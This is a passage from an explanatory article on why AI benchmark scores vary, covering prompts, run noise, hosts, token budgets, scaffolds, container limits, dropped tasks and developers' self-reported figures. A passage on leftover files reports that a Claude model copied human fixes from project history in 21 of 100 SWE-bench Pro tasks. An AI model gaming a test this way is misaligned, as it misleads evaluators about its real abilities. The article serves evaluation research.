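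Larger gaps need another explanation. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's runs averaged 55% over 16 attempts at the benchmark. Epoch AI thinks the settings differed but can't tell which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

Epoch AI compared four code libraries that use different prompts and default temperatures. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss at high reasoning effort, average scores on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. It did not find the differences statistically significant, because GPQA-Diamond is so small and because scores varied about as much when it repeated a single implementation. The second reason is stronger because every setting was tested on the same questions. A large effect is therefore unlikely for this model, but an effect of two or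 three points could have gone undetected. The highest average would reach the hypothetical 80% trigger described earlier, and the lowest would fall six points short.

### Why identical runs of an agent differ

Agents' scores also vary from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks, covering 12 configurations with ten runs of 500 tasks each. The best and worst runs of each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation was no smaller at a temperature of 0, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

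A small difference can then change the rest of a run. In two runs at a temperature of 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a web programming library. The 94th token was "search" in one run and "check" in the other. The "search" run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the "check" run looked through the whole directory and solved the task.

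A single run is therefore poor evidence of a small improvement. With the median variation in these tests, an evaluator would need about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference, but only one run of each to detect a ten-point difference.

### Where the model runs

Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, four times each, and found that scores differed between hosts for every model. It retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. This is harsher than its normal practice, but it shows what a less careful evaluator might publish.

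Some hosts rejected requests because too many arrived at once. Others returned empty or unfinished answers, or applied a lower output limit than they advertised. A few answers ran past the ten-minute limit, and occasionally a model repeated the same passage until it ran out of tokens. Amazon's Bedrock service did not get the right reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many hosts, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels.

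The refused requests are the least worrying of these faults because they produce an error message and the evaluator can try again. When the reasoning setting was lost, the answers were still complete and readable, so only a comparison between reasoning levels exposed the fault. Epoch AI also found that hosts made more mistakes with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the more established Qwen3. Independent evaluators want to test models as soon as they come out, which is when hosting is least reliable.

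OpenRouter now compares hosts continuously on its *GPQA Diamond* page, partly to catch faulty ones. OpenRouter also sells access to these hosts, and it paid for the requests that Epoch AI sent through its platform. In November 2026, none of the 20 highest-scoring models had a listed standard deviation above one point. Two lower-scoring models, at 72.1% and 63.7%, had standard deviations of more than 13 points.

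The software that runs the model also affects scores, even when evaluators use their own machines. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. The success rate of attempts to get around a model's refusals varied by 8.9 points, so the choice of software can also affect safety tests of refusals. Some of the variation came from default settings that an evaluator could correct, and some from rounding. Bugs can have larger effects. According to Lambert, three bugs in the widely used program vLLM kept Kimi K2's rate of successful tool calls below 20%, and the rate rose to 99.9% after the developers fixed them.

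Closed models have fewer hosts, but the evaluator still has to choose a programming interface. Many companies accept requests in the format of OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, so evaluators can easily test many models with the same code. Some models do better through their developer's own interface. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point gain on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, from its own interface. Both companies have an interest in promoting their interfaces, but the tripling of GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 makes such reports plausible. Epoch AI says it uses Chat Completions for OpenAI's models, so its scores for them may be somewhat low on tasks with many steps.

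### Scores as a function of the token budget

An agent's token budget covers everything it reads, thinks and writes over the many turns of an attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured how scores change as this budget grows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a conversation grew too long, the model summarized the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but learned whether each answer was correct in only half of the attempts.

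The table shows the average gain from increasing the token budget from the typical published level (the upper end, where there is a range) to the largest tested. The last two columns compare using the largest budget on one long attempt with splitting it equally across ten attempts, only one of which has to succeed.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | One long attempt (%) | Ten short attempts (%) |
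|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1 | 78.4 |

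Tokens still matter on the two software benchmarks, although the gains there are small and evaluators already allow millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from guessing again. Between the first submission and the last, scores rose by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. Even without feedback, an attempt counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, so these figures are closer to pass@k than to the accuracy a user would see from one final answer. The FrontierMath gain was measured on only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

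On all five benchmarks, ten short attempts beat one long attempt on average, but not for every model. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt. Pass@10 can fall below pass@1 here because each of the ten attempts gets only a tenth of the tokens. The newer models generally gained less from splitting the token budget because they made better use of a long attempt.

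The need for large token budgets is clearest in hacking tests. On 71 exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. About 8% of the exercises were solved only after a model had used at least 10 million tokens. An earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that performance on simulated network attacks rose by a roughly constant amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no plateau. In one of these simulations, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

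A fixed token budget lowers scores most on long tasks, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for an hour of human work and billions for a week of it. AISI also calculated the length, in human time, of hacking tasks that a leading model has an 80% chance of completing. It was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the estimated trend in task length over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A developer that keeps its test budget fixed while its models improve could therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

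Even when a score stops rising before the tokens run out, the model may not have reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and on three of their five benchmarks, more than 90% of the unsolved attempts ended this way. A better scaffold might have got some of those models to try a different approach.

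## Agent scaffolds, tools and computing environments

A scaffold controls what the model sees at each step, which actions it can take and when the attempt ends. It can also get a stalled model to try something else. Two evaluators with different scaffolds can therefore get very different scores from the same model weights, tasks and token budget.

### One task from start to finish

Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source Python project and the project's code from before the fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes Epoch's setup in enough detail for us to follow a task through it. Suppose the report is about a Django function that crashes when given an empty list.

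The evaluator first starts a container, an isolated computing environment with its own files and software. Epoch AI cuts off the network and removes the project history from after the bug report so the model can't look up the human fix. The first prompt contains the bug report, the available tools, the token budget and an instruction not to change the tests.

A language model only produces text, so the scaffold has to carry out its actions. Here the model might output a request to search for the function's name. The scaffold runs the search in the container and adds the output to the conversation. Epoch AI's scaffold offers a command line and two file-editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. SWE-agent, a scaffold built for this kind of work, has its own search tool, shows files 100 lines at a time and checks edits for coding errors (Brand and Denain, *What skills does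 SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025).

The model keeps no memory between turns, so the scaffold sends it the whole conversation each time. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation reaches 200,000 tokens after 100 turns. By then the model has read a total of 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million tokens. Some models can't take in more than 200,000 tokens at once, so the scaffold has to shorten the conversation. It can delete the oldest outputs, which might include the file where the model found the cause of a crash. It can also ask the model for a summary, which might leave out a detail such as a line number.

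If a model calls a file-editing tool without naming the file, one scaffold may return the error message and leave the model to correct the call, another may repeat the tool's instructions, and a third may end the attempt. In Epoch AI's 2025 runs with SWE-agent's tools, Brand and Denain found that some models often could not call the tools and failed tasks as a result.

The attempt normally ends when the model submits its work. If the model uses 2 million new tokens or rereads 20 million stored ones before submitting, Epoch AI's scaffold makes it submit the code as it stands. This rarely happens unless the model is stuck in a loop. Other scaffolds limit the number of turns instead. After the attempt ends, the evaluator runs the project's tests. The attempt succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

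### Why identical weights give different results

A model's next step depends on the text in its context, and the scaffold, tools and computing environment all change that text. For example, a search tool that returns ten relevant lines gives the model more useful input than one that returns a whole file. These differences build up because each step starts from the results of the last.

Training also matters because developers train their models to work with some scaffolds more than others, according to Brand and Denain. A model may therefore struggle with tools that another model uses easily. Adding tools doesn't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and saw the agent's success rate rise from 80% to 100%.

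A scaffold's instructions can also conflict with the benchmark's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a conflict in AssistantBench, a test of web research. The benchmark tells models to leave the answer blank if they can't find the information, but the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the benchmark scored the explanation as a wrong answer.

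Commercial coding agents can also do badly in unattended tests because nobody is there to answer them. SWE-rebench, another software-repair leaderboard, notes that Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Junie (JetBrains) may ask a question or wait for confirmation instead of changing the code, which is sensible when a person is using them.

### Differences on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

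According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and by up to 11 points for GPT-5, as mentioned earlier. Older models show even larger differences. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for a version of its R1 model with a scaffold called Agentless, while Epoch AI got 33% with SWE-agent's tools, according to Brand and Denain. Other settings may have contributed to this gap, since the two scores come from different evaluators.

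In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, containers and token limits at the same time and retested key models. It says performance improved significantly, although the models were the same. A chart combining the old and new results would have shown an apparent jump in AI progress that came from Epoch AI's software, and the default chart now omits the old results. The day after the upgrade, Epoch AI added support for Claude Code and Codex.

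SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, which usually need larger code changes than those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it as a replacement because models had increasingly seen the older benchmark's material in training. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after finding that 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, according to Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code*. Broken tasks probably affect the level of the scores more than the differences between scaffolds, because all scaffolds are tested on the same tasks.

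Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with Scale's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* takes both scores from Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The 9.5-point gap is well beyond the ±3.6-point margin that Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* gives for the lower score. But the comparison was not controlled, and public scaffolds differ in many ways at once.

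The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tested the same model with Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. The model scored 51.4%, almost the same as the 51.6% Anthropic reported. More than half of the gap between 45.9% and 55.4% can therefore be closed without any of Claude Code's special features. The table shows the results from CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. CAIS also ran the OpenAI models with Codex.

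| Model | Terminus-2 (%) | Codex (%) | Developer's reported score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | – | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | – | 53.4 |

The score of the smaller GPT-5.4 nano depends more on the scaffold than GPT-5.4's does. GPT-5.4 leads nano by 13 points with Terminus-2 but by less than 3 with Codex. The older GPT-5 gained even more from Codex, about 25 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher with CAIS's bare command line than in Anthropic's report, so a developer's own score isn't always the highest.

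In a small controlled experiment, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* tested three models with each of three scaffolds. Each combination attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, always with a limit of 50 steps. The improved scaffold shortened the conversation and retried failed tool calls, while the minimal one did neither. The full scaffold did both, and also checked the model's work, detected loops and could return to an earlier state.

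| Model | Minimal scaffold (%) | Improved scaffold (%) | Full scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. The paper concludes that scaffolds often matter more than models on long tasks. The experiment provides little evidence about how often, because the researchers chose three models that were close together on a public leaderboard and three scaffolds that were deliberately very different. The ranking changes are even weaker evidence. The order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, but two of those reversals depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 with the improved scaffold, a difference of one success in 200 attempts.

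Scores may differ much less between scaffolds that are all well developed. For *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, the Belgian research centre imec ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Pi) with two open-weight models on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. All six combinations solved between 28 and 33 tasks. Costs varied more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex solved 33 tasks for about $23 of computing, and Claude Code solved 32 for $45.

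A test with 64 tasks could easily miss a difference of five points. imec also left out of Pi's results the runs with a recurring fault, in which agents repeated themselves until a four-hour limit stopped them. A stricter evaluator would have counted those runs as failures. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence, which shows the largest differences when one scaffold is very basic or suits the model badly. An evaluator who avoids such scaffolds has probably removed much of the problem.

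### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to compare models, scaffolds and benchmarks systematically. Their software can run any scaffold on any of nine benchmarks, and they used it for 21,730 attempts with nine models at a cost of about $40,000. Previously, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold.

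The team compared benchmark-specific scaffolds with its own general-purpose scaffold. The specialized scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent must reproduce scientific papers' results from their code. The better scaffold also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models with SeeAct.

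Some of the gaps exceed 30 percentage points. On the 50 software tasks, GPT-5 scored 46% with SWE-agent and 12% with the general scaffold, and o4-mini at high reasoning effort scored 50% and 2%. Most of these figures come from single runs, which are imprecise with so few tasks. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 with SWE-agent scored 54% and 68%, according to Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard. Chance alone can't explain a drop from 50% to 2%. A model that solves one task in 50 is probably failing to operate the scaffold, so its score, like those affected by the answer-extraction failures described earlier, is weak evidence of its ability to repair software.

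HAL's own scaffold for CORE-Bench soon became outdated. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* recounts that, about a week after the team published results for Claude Opus 4.5, the researcher Nicholas Carlini showed that the model did far better with a scaffold based on Claude Code. The model scored 77.8%, which rose to 95.5% after people corrected errors in the automatic grading. On Princeton University's *HAL* page, the team now calls the benchmark solved.

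Claude Opus 4.5 gained a lot from Claude Code, but Claude Opus 4.1, a slightly older model, showed no sign of a similar gain. Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% with HAL's specialized scaffold and 42.2% with Claude Code, according to Princeton University's *Claude Code* results. The difference is only four tasks out of 45, so it may be chance. An evaluator who had used the older model to choose between the scaffolds would probably have kept the wrong one for the newer model.

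### The 28-point difference for Claude Opus 4.7

A widely quoted figure, a 28-point swing in Claude Opus 4.7's score, comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a study by an independent researcher. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace registered the hypotheses and design in advance and gave each model three attempts at each of 139 questions, 53 easier (Level 1) and 86 harder (Level 2).

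The simplest of the three scaffolds, ReAct, lets a model alternate between reasoning and acting. The second has the model play three roles: planning the work, carrying it out and reviewing progress. The third has it write a full plan first and then follow it. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold.

The 28-point gap is uncertain because Anthropic's web-fetching tool sometimes returned an error code that the connecting software couldn't read, which ended the attempt. These errors mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds, and Starace excluded the affected attempts. Counting them as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them is fairer to the model, but it could exaggerate the gap if the errors occurred on harder questions. The true effect is therefore probably between 14 and 28 points.

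The gap reflects the scaffolds' tools as well as how they organize the work, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Those two structured scaffolds make a cleaner comparison because their tools were identical. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% when it had to plan everything first, clearly below its score with three roles, so a structure that suits a strong model can evidently hurt a weak one.

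Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 17 points on the harder questions, and GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6. A developer can't assume that the scaffold will affect scores less as its models improve, especially on tests hard enough to be informative about those models.

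All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, to save money. Reasoning might partly replace a scaffold's planning step, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

### Memory, processors and time

The container a task runs in can affect a score even when the scaffold stays the same. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the containers.

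Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processor capacity. Anthropic had guaranteed each container that amount and shut down any that exceeded it, so a brief surge in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's hosting service allowed such surges. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

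With no limit on container resources, the model scored 6 points higher than under strict enforcement. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut container failures from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit prevented failures in only another 1.6% of attempts, yet the score rose by almost 4 points, because the model could also solve tasks that it could not solve within the limit.

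One task involved fitting a statistical model to data. Some AI models first installed a large set of data-science packages, which used up the memory before they had written any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and were unaffected. Raising the memory limit therefore shifts the advantage from models that use little memory to those that make good use of large tools.

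The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the task is shut down, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. It also advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the setups matched. For a safety test, a generous limit is usually more realistic, since an attacker can rent a bigger machine.

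Time limits can cause failures that look like the model's fault. According to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, one contributor found that Scale's software for grading SWE-bench Pro locally stopped waiting for tests after 60 seconds and recorded the task as unsolved, even if the tests just needed more time.

Files left in the container can raise scores. Some SWE-bench Pro containers included the project's full history, so a model could find the human fix and copy it. Morph describes a user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 21 of 100 tasks with mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold. The original SWE-agent hid the history folder when it listed files, so models were less likely to notice it. Scores may therefore differ between two scaffolds partly because one makes cheating easier. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, where the fixes are public, but warns that stronger models may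 find other ways to cheat.

### A common scaffold or a tuned one

Evaluators usually compare models by giving them all the same simple scaffold, so that the result depends on the model. SWE-bench has a leaderboard open to any system and a separate comparison of language models, in which each model has only mini-SWE-agent and a command line. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, used a command-line scaffold for the same reason.

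Testing models with the same interface measures how well each works with that interface, and another interface can change the ranking, as on ARC-AGI-3. In CAIS's results, Claude Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 6 points when both use Terminus-2. In the developers' figures, GPT-5.4 wins by 4 points. The first result shows which model does better with a bare command line. The second compares two companies' chosen configurations, which may differ in more than the scaffold. Neither result settles which model is better at repairing software.

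A leaderboard that looks standardized may also mix setups. Scale Labs ran the top five models on its public board with mini-SWE-agent and the sixth, Claude Opus 4.5, with an earlier scaffold. Some lower entries had a limit of 50 turns, while the rest had 250. Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.5 by 6 points on this board. The change of scaffold probably isn't the reason, because CAIS found a lead of about 5 points when it ran both models with the same scaffold.

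Testing each model with a scaffold tuned to it measures what the model and software can do together. That combination is closer to what a customer buys or an attacker would build, and testing it narrows the elicitation gap. The gain in score can be modest. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which asks questions about large codebases, GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 with Codex and 36.3 with mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 with Claude Code and 30 with mini-SWE-agent.

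Tuned scaffolds make models harder to compare because the scores partly reflect the evaluator's effort. Starace notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less for the others. A model that gets three weeks of an engineer's time may beat an equally capable one that gets a day. Running every model with several scaffolds would show how much the ranking depends on the scaffold, but it multiplies the cost. Starace suggests trying at least one alternative, which is enough to reveal a score that depends heavily on the scaffold.

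Tuning becomes fitting to the test when the improvement depends on the benchmark's particular questions. Retrying failed commands or supplying the tools a model was trained with should help on almost any task. Instructions for reproducing scientific papers help only with that kind of work, which is acceptable if the evaluator's claims are limited to it. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service test, included questions from the benchmark among its worked examples, and they discarded all results from that scaffold.

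Fitting can also happen without any leaked answers. Suppose an engineer tries 20 equally good versions of a prompt, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best score will be about 2.8 points above the true level on average, so an engineer who reports it will be reporting an improvement that doesn't exist. Epoch AI warns about this kind of hill-climbing when evaluators customize a scaffold for each model.

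As with prompts, the safeguard is to report results on tasks that were not used to tune the scaffold. Scale Labs keeps 276 SWE-bench Pro tasks from startups' private code, which could serve this purpose. Scores are generally lower on those tasks with any scaffold, so the evaluator should check whether the tuned scaffold keeps its lead over a plain one. If the lead disappears, it came from fitting the scaffold to the tasks used for tuning.

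In a safety test, evaluators should be willing to tune the scaffold to the kind of attack being tested, even at the risk of overfitting, because real attackers tune their tools too. Someone trying to break into a single network doesn't need a scaffold that works anywhere else. But giving the agent hints from the benchmark's answer key is unrealistic, because attackers have no answer key for a real target.

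## Which questions are counted and who reports the score

Two evaluators with the same scaffold, settings and scoring rule can still report different scores if they count different tasks. For example, one may leave out tasks that won't run on its machines or discard attempts that crashed.

### Missing tasks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI reported its scores on a subset of 477, averaging four trials. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 from Claude 4 onwards.

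Suppose a model scores 70% on the 477 tasks, which is the equivalent of solving 333.9 of them. If it would fail all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set is 333.9/500, or 66.8%. If it would solve all 23, its score is 356.9/500, or 71.4%. In general, a score s on m of a benchmark's N tasks is compatible with any full-set score in this range:

s × m/N  to  s × m/N + (N − m)/N

The range is as wide as the share of tasks missing, which is 4.6 percentage points for OpenAI's subset and 2.2 for Anthropic's. If one model scores 70% on 477 tasks and another scores 71% on all 500, those scores therefore don't show which model would score higher on the full set, even before allowing for chance.

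Neither end of the range is likely. If the missing tasks are as hard as the others, the full-set score is also 70%. Whether they are depends on why the developer dropped them. A task that fails because an old software package no longer installs is probably of average difficulty, but one that takes too long to test may well be harder than average, in which case dropping it raises the score. A developer that lists the tasks it dropped lets others recalculate their scores on the same subset.

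Anthropic also changed other parts of its setup. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a command line, a file editor and a planning tool, then removed the planning tool and turned off reasoning for Claude 4. It averaged five trials for Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6, this time with reasoning on. It went back to five trials for Mythos and Opus 4.7, at maximum reasoning effort. Google averaged ten trials for Gemini 3.

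The number of trials matters least of these changes because it affects only the precision of the average. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard deviation of the average is 0.7 points with five runs and 0.3 with 25. Turning on reasoning can raise the score itself, so part of the improvement from one Claude model to the next may come from the change in setup.

The number of attempts matters more when the evaluator takes a majority vote. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, OpenAI took the majority answer from 64 attempts for o1 and from eight for o3. For GPT-5, OpenAI apparently stopped voting and added tools, and it warned readers not to compare scores with and without tools.

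### Errors and refusals

Whoever reports a score can count an attempt that never produces an answer as a failure or leave it out of the total. *Reference Tables*, from the software company nilenso, lists how attempts ended when two models worked through 730 SWE-bench Pro tasks. GPT-5 solved 265 tasks but hit an error before submitting anything on 107, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 319 and failed to submit on 12.

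| Treatment of attempts with no submission | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 36.3 | 43.7 | 7.4 |
| Left out | 42.5 | 44.4 | 1.9 |

Three quarters of Sonnet's lead disappears when the evaluator leaves these attempts out. Which treatment is fairer depends on the cause. A failure should count against GPT-5 if the model filled its context with useless output, but if the host dropped the connection, the evaluator should run the task again. Leaving attempts out also tends to inflate a model's score, because long, difficult tasks are more likely to hit a limit. By the same method used for missing tasks, GPT-5 could have scored between 36.3% and 51.0% without the errors.

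Refusals cause a similar problem. Anthropic's Fable models have safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity requests. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it compared the model with Fable on several tests but didn't handle refusals the same way on all of them. It left Fable out of three life-science tests because Fable refused most of the questions. On a medical test, it had Claude Opus 5 answer whatever Fable 5.1 refused. On ExploitGym, a hacking test, it used the scores of Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. Each choice is reasonable, but the medical score combines answers from two models, and the hacking score comes from a version that most customers can't use.

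Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI also noted that Fable's leaderboard score excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Counting those tasks as failures would widen OpenAI's lead. A customer who received the fallback model's answers might prefer to count whatever score those answers earned.

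### Different versions of the same benchmark

Claude Opus 5 has at least three scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that Anthropic reported 75.4%, which Google copied into its own table, while Meta reported 68.3%. OpenAI's table lists 70.2%, based on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. The benchmark's creators had produced the Claude scores OpenAI used, under the official settings. OpenAI notes that Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading.

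The gap is much larger on AutomationBench. Marie found that Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6% in Anthropic's and 46.7% in Meta's. Opus 5 ranks higher in both tables, but if a safety framework set its trigger score at 40%, both models would exceed it in Meta's table and neither would in Anthropic's. Marie suggests that the companies used different versions, scaffolds, budgets or scoring rules, but nobody has shown which of these mattered.

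Correcting a benchmark also changes what its scores mean. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI found about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to be broken but did not say which ones. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At most about 30 of those 80.3 points can come from broken tasks, so the leading model solved between about 72% and 100% of the sound ones. Anyone with the list of broken tasks and the model's result on each task could calculate the exact percentage.

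A developer can also misdescribe its own version of a test. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its account of how it had run BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test. It had described a grading change that it had not yet made when it produced the published scores.

### Hidden methods, selective publication and inflation

Critics of self-reported scores often treat three different complaints as one. A developer may disclose too little about its method for anyone to reproduce the score, though the score may still be accurate. It may publish accurate results but leave out the unfavourable ones. Or the score may be inflated, meaning the model would not achieve it under the conditions the developer implies, perhaps because the questions were in its training data or because the developer presented a majority vote as a single attempt.

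Epoch AI checked whether developers' reported scores on GPQA-Diamond were inflated. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared the developer's score with the one it had measured itself.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
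| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. (Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed.)

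The significance test is weak because Epoch AI's standard errors are between 2 and 3.2 points, so a difference had to exceed about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Those errors also overstate the uncertainty when two evaluators use the same questions, as explained earlier. The raw differences are better evidence. All are below three points, which rules out large inflation for these models on this benchmark. Six of the seven scores that developers published themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average across all seven is 1.1 points higher. That could be chance or slightly better settings. Inflation may be larger on agent benchmarks, which leave a developer many more choices and cost outsiders much more to rerun.

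The 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, described earlier, is a counterexample on the same benchmark. Anthropic's 65% was more than three standard errors above Epoch AI's 55%. Epoch AI's strict format rule might account for some of the gap. Without knowing the prompt and temperature Anthropic used, nobody outside the company can tell whether its score was also inflated.

### FrontierMath and o3

The best-known dispute of this kind was over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of research-level mathematics. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored over 25%, when no other model had reached 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released and got about 10%.

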